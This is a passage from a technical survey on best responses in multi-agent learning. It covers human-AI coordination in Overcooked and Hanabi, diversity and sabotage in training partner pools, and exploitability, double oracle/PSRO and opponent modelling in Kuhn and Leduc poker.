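In most layouts, an agent trained directly with the human model never learned to cook properly and left all the scoring to the human model. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing it with the human model. In Cramped Room, the agent trained only with itself for 500,000 steps, and the share of self-play then fell steadily to zero at 3 million steps. The transition ran from 1 to 7 million steps in Asymmetric Advantages, from 2 to 6 million in Coordination Ring and from 1 to 4 million in Counter Circuit.

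This partly supports an exploration explanation. Direct training missed a better response to the same fixed partner, which the agent could learn from a different starting point. The learners that kept defecting against a partner who would have cooperated failed in the same way. Here, unlike in the walled kitchen, the agent could see the full state.

The agent's problem was probably less that rewards were rare than that they arrived whatever it did. A competent partner serves soup even if the agent stands still, and a clumsy beginner mostly gets in the way. Forced Coordination fits this account. Neither player can earn anything there without the other, so if rare rewards were the main obstacle, this layout should have needed self-play most. It was the only one that didn't need it. (Temporary bonuses for steps such as putting an onion in a pot also made early rewards less rare.)

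Carroll and colleagues report that the schedule improved performance, but they don't give scores with and without it or test whether more random exploration would have worked as well. Even with the schedule, the trained agent still left most of the hard work to its partner when it started in one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages.

### Unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. The imitation model plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it sees more situations, which might help even if the model did not resemble a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population agents should also have seen more variety and still did badly.

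Later evidence makes this explanation more plausible. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per layout and then paired them with each other. They trained another ten the same way, but started each game from a state saved during games between different agents. These agents still trained only with themselves, so they couldn't learn a shared convention, but they learned what to do in situations that other agents create.

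| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with itself | With another agent | Varied starting states: with itself | With another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed almost all of the loss from changing partners. In Counter Circuit they removed more than half of it, leaving a loss of 44 points, and in Coordination Ring they removed about 40%, leaving 71 points. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain much of the loss but not all of it. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later played together, so the test was easier than playing with a partner from outside that group.

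A small guessing game shows how an apparent failure to coordinate can come entirely from unfamiliar situations. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered light then comes on, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button the player pressed, so the other player could guess correctly with any partner. But in self-play each pair used only a few buttons, and the guesser failed when a new partner pressed others. A best response to a partner that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

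Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers. Their new version hides information from the players, and varied starting states alone are not enough to solve it.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains an agent with partners that follow different conventions and uses no human data. When paired with a population-trained partner, this agent outscored Carroll and colleagues' best response to the human model in most layouts. But that partner wasn't human, so a model of human play had no special value in this test.

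### Training partners that sabotage the game

Researchers who want an agent to work with many kinds of partner often generate a varied pool to train it with. One approach looks for partners that do well with their own intended teammate and badly with everyone else's. If $\rho_i$ is a training partner and $\pi_i$ its intended teammate, the method maximises

$$\sum_i u(\pi_i,\rho_i)-\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}u(\pi_j,\rho_i)$$

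where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it penalises success with the wrong teammate. The aim is to produce different conventions, but a partner can also lower the second term by sabotage. It checks whether its teammate behaves as expected and, if not, ruins the game.

Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2024), point out that an agent can learn to earn high rewards with such a partner only if it happens to copy the intended teammate's actions while exploring. If the partner checks the first five moves in Overcooked, an agent that picks at random among the six possible actions passes the check in one game out of $6^5=7{,}776$. The repeated prisoner's dilemma partner that waits for three cooperations is much easier to win over, because the agent can try again at any time, whereas a saboteur may allow only one attempt per game.

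Rahman and colleagues still chose not to exclude sabotaging partners in general, because an agent might meet one. In their experiments, the agents couldn't observe their teammates, so this kind of sabotage couldn't arise.

They also show that the same objective can leave out useful partners. In one of their games, two players each choose A, B or C. They earn 10 if both choose A, and 6 if both choose B or both choose C. A with B earns nothing, and C with either A or B earns 4. A pool of three partners should contain one that plays each action, since each action has a different best response. This pool scores $22-16\alpha$ on the objective. A pool with one A player and two B players scores $22-12\alpha$, which is higher for any positive $\alpha$, so the objective favors adding a second B player over a C player.

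Their alternative requires each partner to do strictly better with its own intended teammate than with any other, which rules out duplicates. It found all three responses, and agents trained with its partners did better with unfamiliar partners in three of four games.

Preventing sabotage is harder because a partner can score badly with a stranger without sabotaging the game. *ROTATE* (2025) proposes judging a partner by the situations it creates. If no teammate could do well from those situations, the partner is sabotaging the game. If some teammate could, the partner may be following a convention that the agent hasn't learned yet, and training with that partner is useful.

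*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead lets partners lower their score with others only when this helps them with their own teammate. It also gives a small game in which earlier remedies fail. Those remedies make it hard for a partner to tell whether it is playing with its intended teammate, but in this game a partner can sabotage without knowing who the other player is, by choosing an action that is worse whatever the other player does.

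Sabotage is hard to recognise in most games, so *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) used a simple movement game in which an agent could ruin the result by leaving the playing area. Partners generated by its method did this less often than those generated by CoMeDi and another existing method.

### When one agent has to suit a whole pool

Even a good pool of partners doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent trained with many partners can settle on a "static, generalist policy", a single way of playing that is acceptable with most of them. Such a policy is easier to learn than several ways of playing plus a method for choosing between them.

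They illustrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, a speaker sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The listener earns 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 for passing. The listener then learns the correct number. Each speaker has its own code for matching signals to numbers and keeps it throughout.

There are 24 possible one-to-one codes. If all are equally likely, a listener that ignores earlier rounds guesses right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average, so it should always pass and earn 0. A listener that remembers earlier rounds can pass when it hears a new signal, then use the answer whenever that signal recurs. After three different signals, it can work out the fourth, so it passes in only three rounds and earns about 13 points.

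Failing to adapt matters less when the pool has fewer codes. With two codes that differ by a swap of the signals for two numbers, the fixed listener earns 8 and the adaptive one about 15. With a single code, both earn 16. Similarly, in Ni and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary best-response agent did about as well as their adaptive method with a small pool but fell behind as the pool grew.

A true best response to the pool would adapt to each partner, because adapting scores higher. So the static compromise is a training failure, like the one in the walled kitchen, where the agents stopped looking at their partner.

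Ni and colleagues address this by dividing the pool into groups and training a specialist for each. They put two pairs of agents in the same group if the pairs still score well after swapping members. During play, other networks estimate what the partner intends to do, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group that fits best.

This method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked layouts when the kitchen was fully visible, and in all seven when the players could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the specialists improved more. The evidence that the single best response had become static is indirect, because it comes mainly from scores and not from comparing how the agent behaved with different partners.

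An agent can also adapt to how skilled its partner is. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes each partner by a single number that is 0 for random play and higher for players who more reliably choose good actions. Its agent, Albatross, trains with simulated partners across this range and estimates the number during play, usually within 20 to 30 steps. Paired with an imitation model of human Overcooked players, Albatross outscored six other methods in every layout except Forced Coordination. A large overestimate of the partner's skill lowered its score considerably.

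### Hanabi and its conventions

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in each colour.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand and uses up one of eight tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise, the team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

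The team has too few hints to describe every card, so good players agree on extra meanings for hints. Agents that train together do the same, but their conventions can be impossible for a person to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used a hint of red or yellow to mean that the newest card was playable. An agent with a human partner therefore has to infer its own cards and what its partner means by a hint.

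### A best response that stays close to human play

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an imitation model on about 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from a public website. The model predicted 64% of human moves. Two copies of it playing together scored 19.7 on average, compared with 15.9 for the people in the data, partly because the model always chose the most likely move. A best response to the model scored 23.2 when paired with it.

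Hu and colleagues suspected that this score overstated how well the best response would play with people. An imitation model has learned nothing about situations that people never create, so its behaviour there is arbitrary. A best response can learn strange moves that happen to make the model play better but would confuse a person.

Their agent, piKL3, discourages such moves. It first improves the human model, using search to find better moves while staying close to human play, and creates versions with different levels of skill. It then learns a best response to these models. To choose a move, it maximises

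$$Q(h,a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid h)$$

where $h$ is what the agent has observed so far, $Q(h,a)$ is the expected score after action $a$ and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the original imitation model. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1. If people choose one move half the time and another once in a thousand, the agent prefers the rare move only if it gains at least $0.1\times\ln 500$, or about 0.6 points. During play, a further search looks for serious mistakes that the agent might make in unfamiliar situations.

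In the first test with people, 56 players of mixed ability each played one game with a human expert, one with the ordinary best response and one with piKL3. None of them knew which partner they were playing with.

| Players | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
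| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The ordinary best response averaged 16.7 with people, far below the 23.2 it had earned with the model, so its score with the model was a poor forecast of its score with people. Some of the drop reflects weaker partners, since the model played better than the average person in its data. Both agents averaged higher than the human experts, by 2.2 and 2.6 points, but each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5, so these differences could be due to chance. There was no clear difference between the two agents.

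In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. With the ordinary best response, the team averaged 21.2 and got a perfect score in 23% of games, compared with 22.2 and 32% with piKL3. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 and 0.058 for these differences, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12, so the advantage of piKL3 is plausible but not established.

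### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore created a public test with simulated human partners. They trained imitation models on 147,621 games from another Hanabi website, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Agents that started from the same imitation models but trained without the penalty no longer worked well with human-like partners.

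The improved proxies were far more reliable. With three players, they scored 0 in 0.3% of games, compared with about 70% for the imitation models alone. In two-player games, the proxies predicted 63% of human moves, slightly fewer than the imitation models.

Entrants may train on 3,079 released games, but they can't practise with the proxies in advance because they play the 1,000 test games with them through a website. Dizdarević and colleagues tested several methods, including a best response to an imitation model, for which they used Carroll and colleagues' schedule of starting in self-play. The table shows mean scores with the proxies.

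| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Best response to a pool of self-play agents | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Imitation, then self-play kept close to it | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Imitation model alone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
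| *Reference:* best response to an imitation model, all the data | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| *Reference:* the proxies themselves | 22.8 | 20.9 |

The best response scored 3.2 points lower with two players and 6.9 lower with three when its human model was trained on the small set of released games instead of the full data. The two-player score was still good, but off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret hints without relying on arbitrary conventions, scored higher without any human data.

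In two-player games, the entries that predicted human moves well were not necessarily good partners. The imitation model was the best predictor but the worst partner, while the best response ranked second as a partner despite being one of the worst predictors.

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

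The reference scores are not an upper limit. Carroll and colleagues' gold standard trained with the proxy it was tested with, but the reference agent trained with an imitation model instead. A best response to the proxies must score at least as high as the proxies do together, because playing as another copy of the proxy is one possible response. With three players, the reference agent scores about two points less than the proxies do together.

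The proxies also represent a particular group of people. The players on this website follow shared written conventions and averaged 23.1 in two-player games, compared with 15.9 in Hu and colleagues' data. An agent that works well with these proxies might do much worse with beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people and name this as the next step.

### Varying both the partner and the kitchen

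*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies Overcooked with 73 human participants. Its method, CECP, varies the kitchen as well as the partner during training, whereas most earlier methods train an agent in the kitchen where it will be tested. CECP first trains several self-play agents across many computer-generated layouts and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then freezes these versions and trains a new agent with them as partners, again across many layouts. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

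Each participant played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with six types of agent, in random order and for 200 steps each. The agents included CECP, CoMeDi, PACE (the method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner) and an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others in both layouts, although it had never trained in either. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

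The study included neither a best response to a human model nor a gold standard, so it shows which agent did best with people but not how much better an ideal partner would have done.

CECP's training partners were no more varied than those of the older methods, at least by Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. CoMeDi's were the most varied. CECP's advantage therefore probably comes from the variety of kitchens and the prediction task. Without that task, CECP agents did worse with unfamiliar agents.

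Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent adapted by comparing its actions in the same situation with early, middle and late versions of its partners. They found reliable differences in all five original layouts. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent was holding an onion and could put it in either of two pots. It usually chose the nearer pot, which would still need another onion, when its partner was well trained, but tended to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself when its partner was less experienced. A single agent trained with a whole pool can therefore still adapt to its partner, although this test shows only that it adapts to skill, not that it can learn an unfamiliar convention.

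## Poker: the best response as a ceiling and as a test

Best responses in the smallest poker games can be exact, even though each player hides a card, unlike the trained best responses in Overcooked and Hanabi. These poker games therefore show how best responses are useful and what goes wrong when they are only approximate.

### A cautious player in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, one of the games PACE played, uses a deck of one Jack, one Queen and one King. Each player puts in 1 chip and gets one card. The first player can check or bet another chip. If the first player bets, the second player either folds, giving up the hand, or calls by matching the bet. If the first player checks, the second player can check or bet, and the first player must then fold or call if the second bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

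*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) tested a poker agent against several simple opponents. One of them, Nit (poker slang for an overcautious player), bets and calls with a King and never with any other card. The table shows an agent's average result when it acts first against Nit and folds if Nit bets.

| Agent's card | If the agent bets | If the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 |
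| Queen | −0.5 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 1 |

When the agent acts first with a Jack, a bet wins 1 chip if Nit has the Queen and folds, and loses 2 if Nit has the King and calls. Checking always loses 1. The best response is to bluff with the Jack and check with the Queen, which earns (−0.5 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. When Nit acts first, the agent should fold to every bet and bluff with the Jack whenever Nit checks, which earns 1/3 of a chip per hand. If the players alternate seats, the best response earns 0.25 chips per hand.

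All of this profit comes from bluffing. An agent that otherwise plays perfectly against Nit but never bets with a Jack earns exactly 0. An equilibrium policy also earns 0, because the extra chips it wins by bluffing are offset by those it loses when it calls with a Queen, since Nit never bluffs.

In a larger game, the calculation works backwards from the end of the hand. In each situation, the program weights each set of cards the opponent might hold by how likely the opponent's policy was to act as it did with those cards. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

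### The most an agent could have won

Murgoci and colleagues use the best response as a ceiling. For an opponent with policy $\pi^o$, it is

$$R_{\mathrm{BR}}(\pi^o)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{agent's winnings per hand}\mid \pi\text{ against }\pi^o\big]$$

and they divide the agent's actual winnings $R$ by it. A fraction of 1 means that the agent won everything available, and 0 means that it broke even. The gold standard for human proxies in Overcooked serves a similar purpose, but it came from training, while this ceiling is exact.

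The agent, AlphaExploitem, is a neural network that reads a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against handmade weak players and earlier versions of itself, in matches of 100 hands. Besides Kuhn poker, it played Leduc hold'em, which has six cards (two each of Jack, Queen and King) and two rounds of betting, with one shared card revealed between the rounds. The table compares average winnings per hand with the average ceiling.

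| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | Agent, history hidden | Agent, with history | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Against new opponents, the agent's share of the average best-response ceiling fell from 72% to 60% in Leduc poker and from 94% to about half in Kuhn poker. In Leduc, the agent won more against new opponents than against familiar ones, but the new opponents were also weaker, so the ceiling was higher.

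To find out how much the agent gained by adapting, Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of past hands from the trained network. Its winnings in Leduc fell by about half. They regard this drop as a lower bound on the gain from adapting, but it could be an overestimate, because a network that learned to rely on past hands may play worse without them than one trained without them.

The ceiling has to match the opponent's actual rule. One of the new Kuhn opponents switches every 50 hands between a player who always folds and an aggressive one. The ceiling is 1.00 against the first and 0.25 against the second, so an agent that knew the schedule could average 0.625. The paper lists a ceiling of 0.333, which is the best an agent can do if it treats the two as a single average player. An agent that noticed the switches could therefore score above 100% of the listed ceiling.

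### Exploitability

The same calculation can test a policy for weaknesses. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of policy $\pi_i$ is what a best-responding opponent $j$ earns against it, minus the amount $v_j$ that the opponent would earn in equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi_i)=\max_{\pi_j}u_j(\pi_i,\pi_j)-v_j$$

When players alternate seats in Kuhn poker, $v_j$ is 0, so Nit's exploitability is 0.25 chips per hand, which is also the ceiling for an agent playing against Nit. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Many papers report NashConv, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept the same policy.

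In large games, researchers have to train an exploiter instead of calculating one, and the exploiter may miss the best response. What it wins then understates the true exploitability:

$$\text{measured exploitability}=\text{true exploitability}-\text{the exploiter's own best-response gap}$$

Since a best-response gap is never negative, the measurement is a lower bound, apart from random error in estimating the exploiter's winnings. If the exploiter never bluffs, Nit's measured exploitability is 0, the correct value for a perfect player. Poor exploration could easily produce such an exploiter. When it acts first with a Jack, checking always loses 1 chip, while its first bluff has a 50% chance of losing 2. A learner that loses this first bluff and never tries another will not find Nit's weakness.

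### Safeguards for trained exploiters

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained agents partly on games simulated by a learned model. They calculated NashConv exactly in Leduc and two other games, but could not in Battleship or in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. In those two games, they froze each policy and trained ten exploiters per seat from different random starting points. They tested each exploiter over 100,000 games, kept the best result for each seat and added the two together.

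Holeček and Lisý describe the exploiters' total winnings as a lower bound and compare only policies tested with the same training budget. In Goofspiel, the exploiters won a total of 0.17 against the policies trained with the learned model, and 0.36 against policies trained by the same method without it. When the two kinds of policy played each other directly, their win rates did not differ noticeably. They trust the exploiter results more than the direct matches, because a direct match shows only how a policy does against one opponent.

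Using ten exploiters protects against one unlucky training run, but all ten learn in the same way and may miss the same flaws. Giving the exploiters an equal budget against each policy doesn't solve this either, since one policy's flaws may be harder to find than another's even if they are no smaller.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters to test Solly, their agent for Liar's Poker. In this game, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. For the three-player version, they trained one exploiter for each seat against two fixed copies of Solly. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

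Dewey and colleagues also call this score a lower bound. They found that a network four times as wide did not win more, so the exploiters were probably not too small. But they don't report changing how the exploiters explored, so the large network could also have missed an effective bluff that the small one never tried. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 is good evidence that Solly lost its most obvious weaknesses during training, but much weaker evidence that 0.25 is close to the true figure.

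### Building an equilibrium from best responses

Best responses can also serve as building blocks for a strong policy. McMahan and colleagues introduced the double oracle algorithm for this in 2003. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a small set of policies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can only choose from their own sets or mix the policies in them.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture, this time considering every policy in the full game.
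4. If neither best response earns more than the player's current mixture, stop. Otherwise, add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. Both now choose paper, and the best response is scissors, so both add that too. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No policy beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops. Double oracle doesn't cycle forever because it keeps the old policies and computes each equilibrium over all of them.

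With exact calculations, the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game. It eventually stops because there are finitely many deterministic policies to add, and at that point neither player can gain by switching to any other policy. In the worst case it has to add every policy, but in many games it needs only a few.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, follows the same steps with approximations. It estimates the payoffs in the restricted game from simulated matches, usually finds the mixture with an approximate solver, and trains each best response by reinforcement learning. Suppose the payoffs and mixture are exact and each trained response earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff. If no response improves on the current mixture, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

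If $\varepsilon$ is unknown, we can't tell from the algorithm stopping how much a player could still gain by switching policies. For example, suppose both players start with Nit as their only policy and the oracle never learns to bluff. The oracle's best result against Nit is then 0, which is also what Nit earns on average against itself, so the algorithm stops at once. But either player could gain 0.25 per hand by switching.

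Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, study a version that adjusts the mixture a little in each round instead of solving every restricted game. Policies that have earned more get more weight. An earlier method, online double oracle, resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a policy. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the weight that the newcomer would have had if it had been there from the start. They can do this without replaying any rounds, because a policy's total payoff against the opponent's past mixtures equals the number of rounds times its payoff against their average:

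$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}u(\pi,\sigma_t)=\tau\,u(\pi,\bar\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\sigma_t$ is the opponent's mixture in round $t$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average of those mixtures over $\tau$ rounds. For example, if two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new policy's weight is 3, the player uses them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each policy a probability of 1/3.

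For the earlier method, exploitability after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the larger of the two players' final numbers of policies. The new method improves this to $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that adding new policies doesn't disturb the existing mixture too much. With 50 policies and a target exploitability of 0.1, the new method needs about 5,000 rounds instead of 20,000, ignoring constants. However, the faster rate covers only exploitation by policies already in the sets. For example, two copies of Nit count as unexploitable by this measure until a policy that bluffs is added.

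### Sharing training games between players

PSRO needs many games because each player trains its best response in separate games. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, tried to reduce the number. In Joint Experience Best Response, all players use their current mixtures to generate one set of games, and each player learns its best response from that shared record. With 10,000 games per best response and 100 iterations, ordinary PSRO needs 2 million games for two players and the shared version needs 1 million.

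These savings come with less exploration. In ordinary PSRO, a learner can try new actions and see how the opponent reacts, but the shared record contains only play from the current mixtures. If both players use Nit, nobody ever bets with a Jack, so the record can't show what that bluff would earn. In Kuhn poker, the shared method nearly matched PSRO because the record covered the whole game. In Leduc, it stopped improving at a much higher exploitability.

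Bighashdel and colleagues tried several remedies. One changed a policy only in situations that appear often enough in the record. This prevents harmful guesses but also rules out actions nobody has tried. Even when they picked the best threshold in every iteration, this version remained far behind PSRO.

Adding exploration while generating the games worked better. With probability $\delta$, a player departs from its current mixture $\sigma_j$ and follows an exploration policy $\nu_j$:

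$$\tilde\sigma_j(a\mid s)=(1-\delta)\,\sigma_j(a\mid s)+\delta\,\nu_j(a\mid s)$$

If $\nu_j$ chose actions at random, the results in Leduc were best at $\delta=0.1$, and above 0.4 they were worse than with no exploration. All players explore in the same games, so each learns to beat opponents who sometimes act at random, although the real opponents do not. If $\nu_j$ was the best response that player $j$ was currently learning, the best value was $\delta=0.5$. This targeted version came close to PSRO's accuracy with half the games. Training the best responses separately in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap, using 1.1 million games in total.

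Bighashdel and colleagues suggest that targeted exploration works well because opponents partly play the policies they are about to adopt, so each learner prepares for the next iteration. Their theorem does not explain this success. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which each player finds a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best one against the exploring opponents. When the algorithm stops, no player can then gain more than

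$$\varepsilon+2R\delta$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At $\delta=0.5$, the second term equals $R$, and no player could ever gain more than that anyway. In Leduc, a player can win or lose at most 13 chips, so $R=26$ and the second term is 5.2 chips per hand even at $\delta=0.1$. The theorem also assumes that a good response can be learned from the record, which is the very thing that failed without exploration. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, each with three random seeds.

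### Learning a fixed opponent's policy

So far, the oracle has had access to its opponent's policy or practised against it. An agent at the poker table has to infer the policy from the hands it plays, and it often doesn't see the opponent's card when someone folds. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) examines when an agent's model of a fixed opponent is certain to approach the opponent's true policy.

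A common Bayesian approach draws a small number of possible policies before the match and updates their probabilities after each hand. This generally fails to find the true policy, even when the right mixture of the candidates would match it exactly. For example, an opponent might play rock, paper and scissors equally often, while the candidates are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their average equals the opponent's policy, but Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the single candidate that best explains the data. If each move has appeared 100 times in 300 rounds, the first candidate has a probability of more than 99%.

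A wrong model can still lead to a best response. Every policy earns 0 against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so the error in this example doesn't lower the payoff. In Ganzfried's other example, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and the closest candidate plays it 50% of the time, but paper is the best response to both.

Ganzfried's method considers every possible policy instead of a short list. Let $y_r$ be the probability that the opponent's policy gives to a sequence of actions $r$ with particular cards. The method finds the values that maximise

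$$\sum_r(\alpha_r-1)\log y_r+\sum_t\log\Big(\sum_{r\in o_t}q_r\,y_r\Big)$$

The $\alpha_r$ represent the agent's beliefs before the match. The set $o_t$ contains every sequence that fits what the agent saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ weights each one by how likely the cards were. For example, if the agent bets with a King and the opponent folds, $o_t$ contains "fold with a Jack" and "fold with a Queen", each with a weight of 1/2. When each $\alpha_r$ is at least 1, any local maximum of the function is also a global maximum, so standard methods can find it efficiently.

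Ganzfried proves that this model converges to the opponent's true policy, with probability one, if the agent keeps using a set of its own policies that meets two conditions:

- No two different opponent policies would produce the same pattern of observations against all the policies in the set.
- The agent uses each policy in the set in a share of hands that doesn't shrink to zero.

He warns that an agent that always plays a best response to its current model may not meet these conditions. This can happen in a variant of the Nit example where the opponent acts second. After a check, the opponent always bets with a Jack or King and bets half the time with a Queen, but it folds a Jack or Queen to any bet. The agent's model is right except that it predicts the opponent will call with a Queen. Under this model, the agent should check with every card, because a bluff with a Jack would always be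 called and checking a King encourages the opponent to bet. The agent then never bets, so it never sees the opponent fold a Queen. It misses out on half a chip whenever it has a Jack, or 1/6 of a chip per hand, no matter how long it plays.

In Ganzfried's experiment, agents played 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker as the first player against each of 100 randomly generated opponents. A best response would have earned 0.576 chips per hand. By the end, the new method was earning 0.573, and three methods that used ten sampled policies were earning between 0.537 and 0.557. The equilibrium policy best suited to each opponent earned only 0.173.

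These conditions favoured exploration. The agent initially assumed that the opponent would call half the time with any card, which made bluffing with a Jack look worthwhile (−0.5 instead of −1). So from the first hands it saw how opponents responded to bets, without having to explore on purpose.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) built exploration into training. Its Leduc agent first learned to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium policy, but it replaced 15% of its actions with random ones. Without these random actions, it would rarely or never have seen how opponents reply to moves that the equilibrium avoids.

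### The cost of a wrong model

After this first stage, Caen and colleagues trained the agent to exploit its opponents, then compared it with an equilibrium policy against 12 new opponents. The agent earned an average of 0.106 big blinds more per hand (the big blind is poker's standard unit of betting). Most of that gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. Against a player who called slightly too often, it earned 0.171 less than the equilibrium policy. Exploiting an opponent with only small flaws can gain little, and a mistake in the model can easily lose more than that.

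The loss can be much larger if the opponent exploits the agent's policy. Against Nit, one best response bets with every Jack and King, checks with Queens, and calls only with a King. This policy earns 0.25 per hand from Nit, but an opponent who knows it can win about 0.42 per hand by calling its bets with a Queen and checking Kings to invite a bluff. An agent that mistakes such an opponent for Nit can therefore lose more per hand than it would have won from Nit.

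Restricted Nash responses, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, limit this risk. The agent prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. At $p=0$ the result is an equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a full best response to the model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found that an intermediate value can give a very good tradeoff between gain and exploitability. Against a Leduc player who called far too often, $p=0.5$ captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. The tradeoff was much worse against an opponent close to equilibrium, where a safe response gained almost nothing.

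Li and Huang turned this into a method for playing an unknown opponent. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and records how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. From this model it calculates restricted responses for several values of $p$. Before playing a response, the agent calculates its exact exploitability and rejects any response above a limit, here 0.15 chips per hand.

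This final check doesn't use the opponent model, so the agent's expected loss relative to equilibrium play stays within the budget (apart from a small numerical error) no matter how wrong the model is, and even if the opponent adapts. In a test against an opponent who recalculated a best response whenever the agent changed its policy, the agent lost about 0.014 chips per hand, compared with 1.79 without the budget.

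The table compares average gains over equilibrium play late in matches of 800 hands, against 24 flawed opponents.

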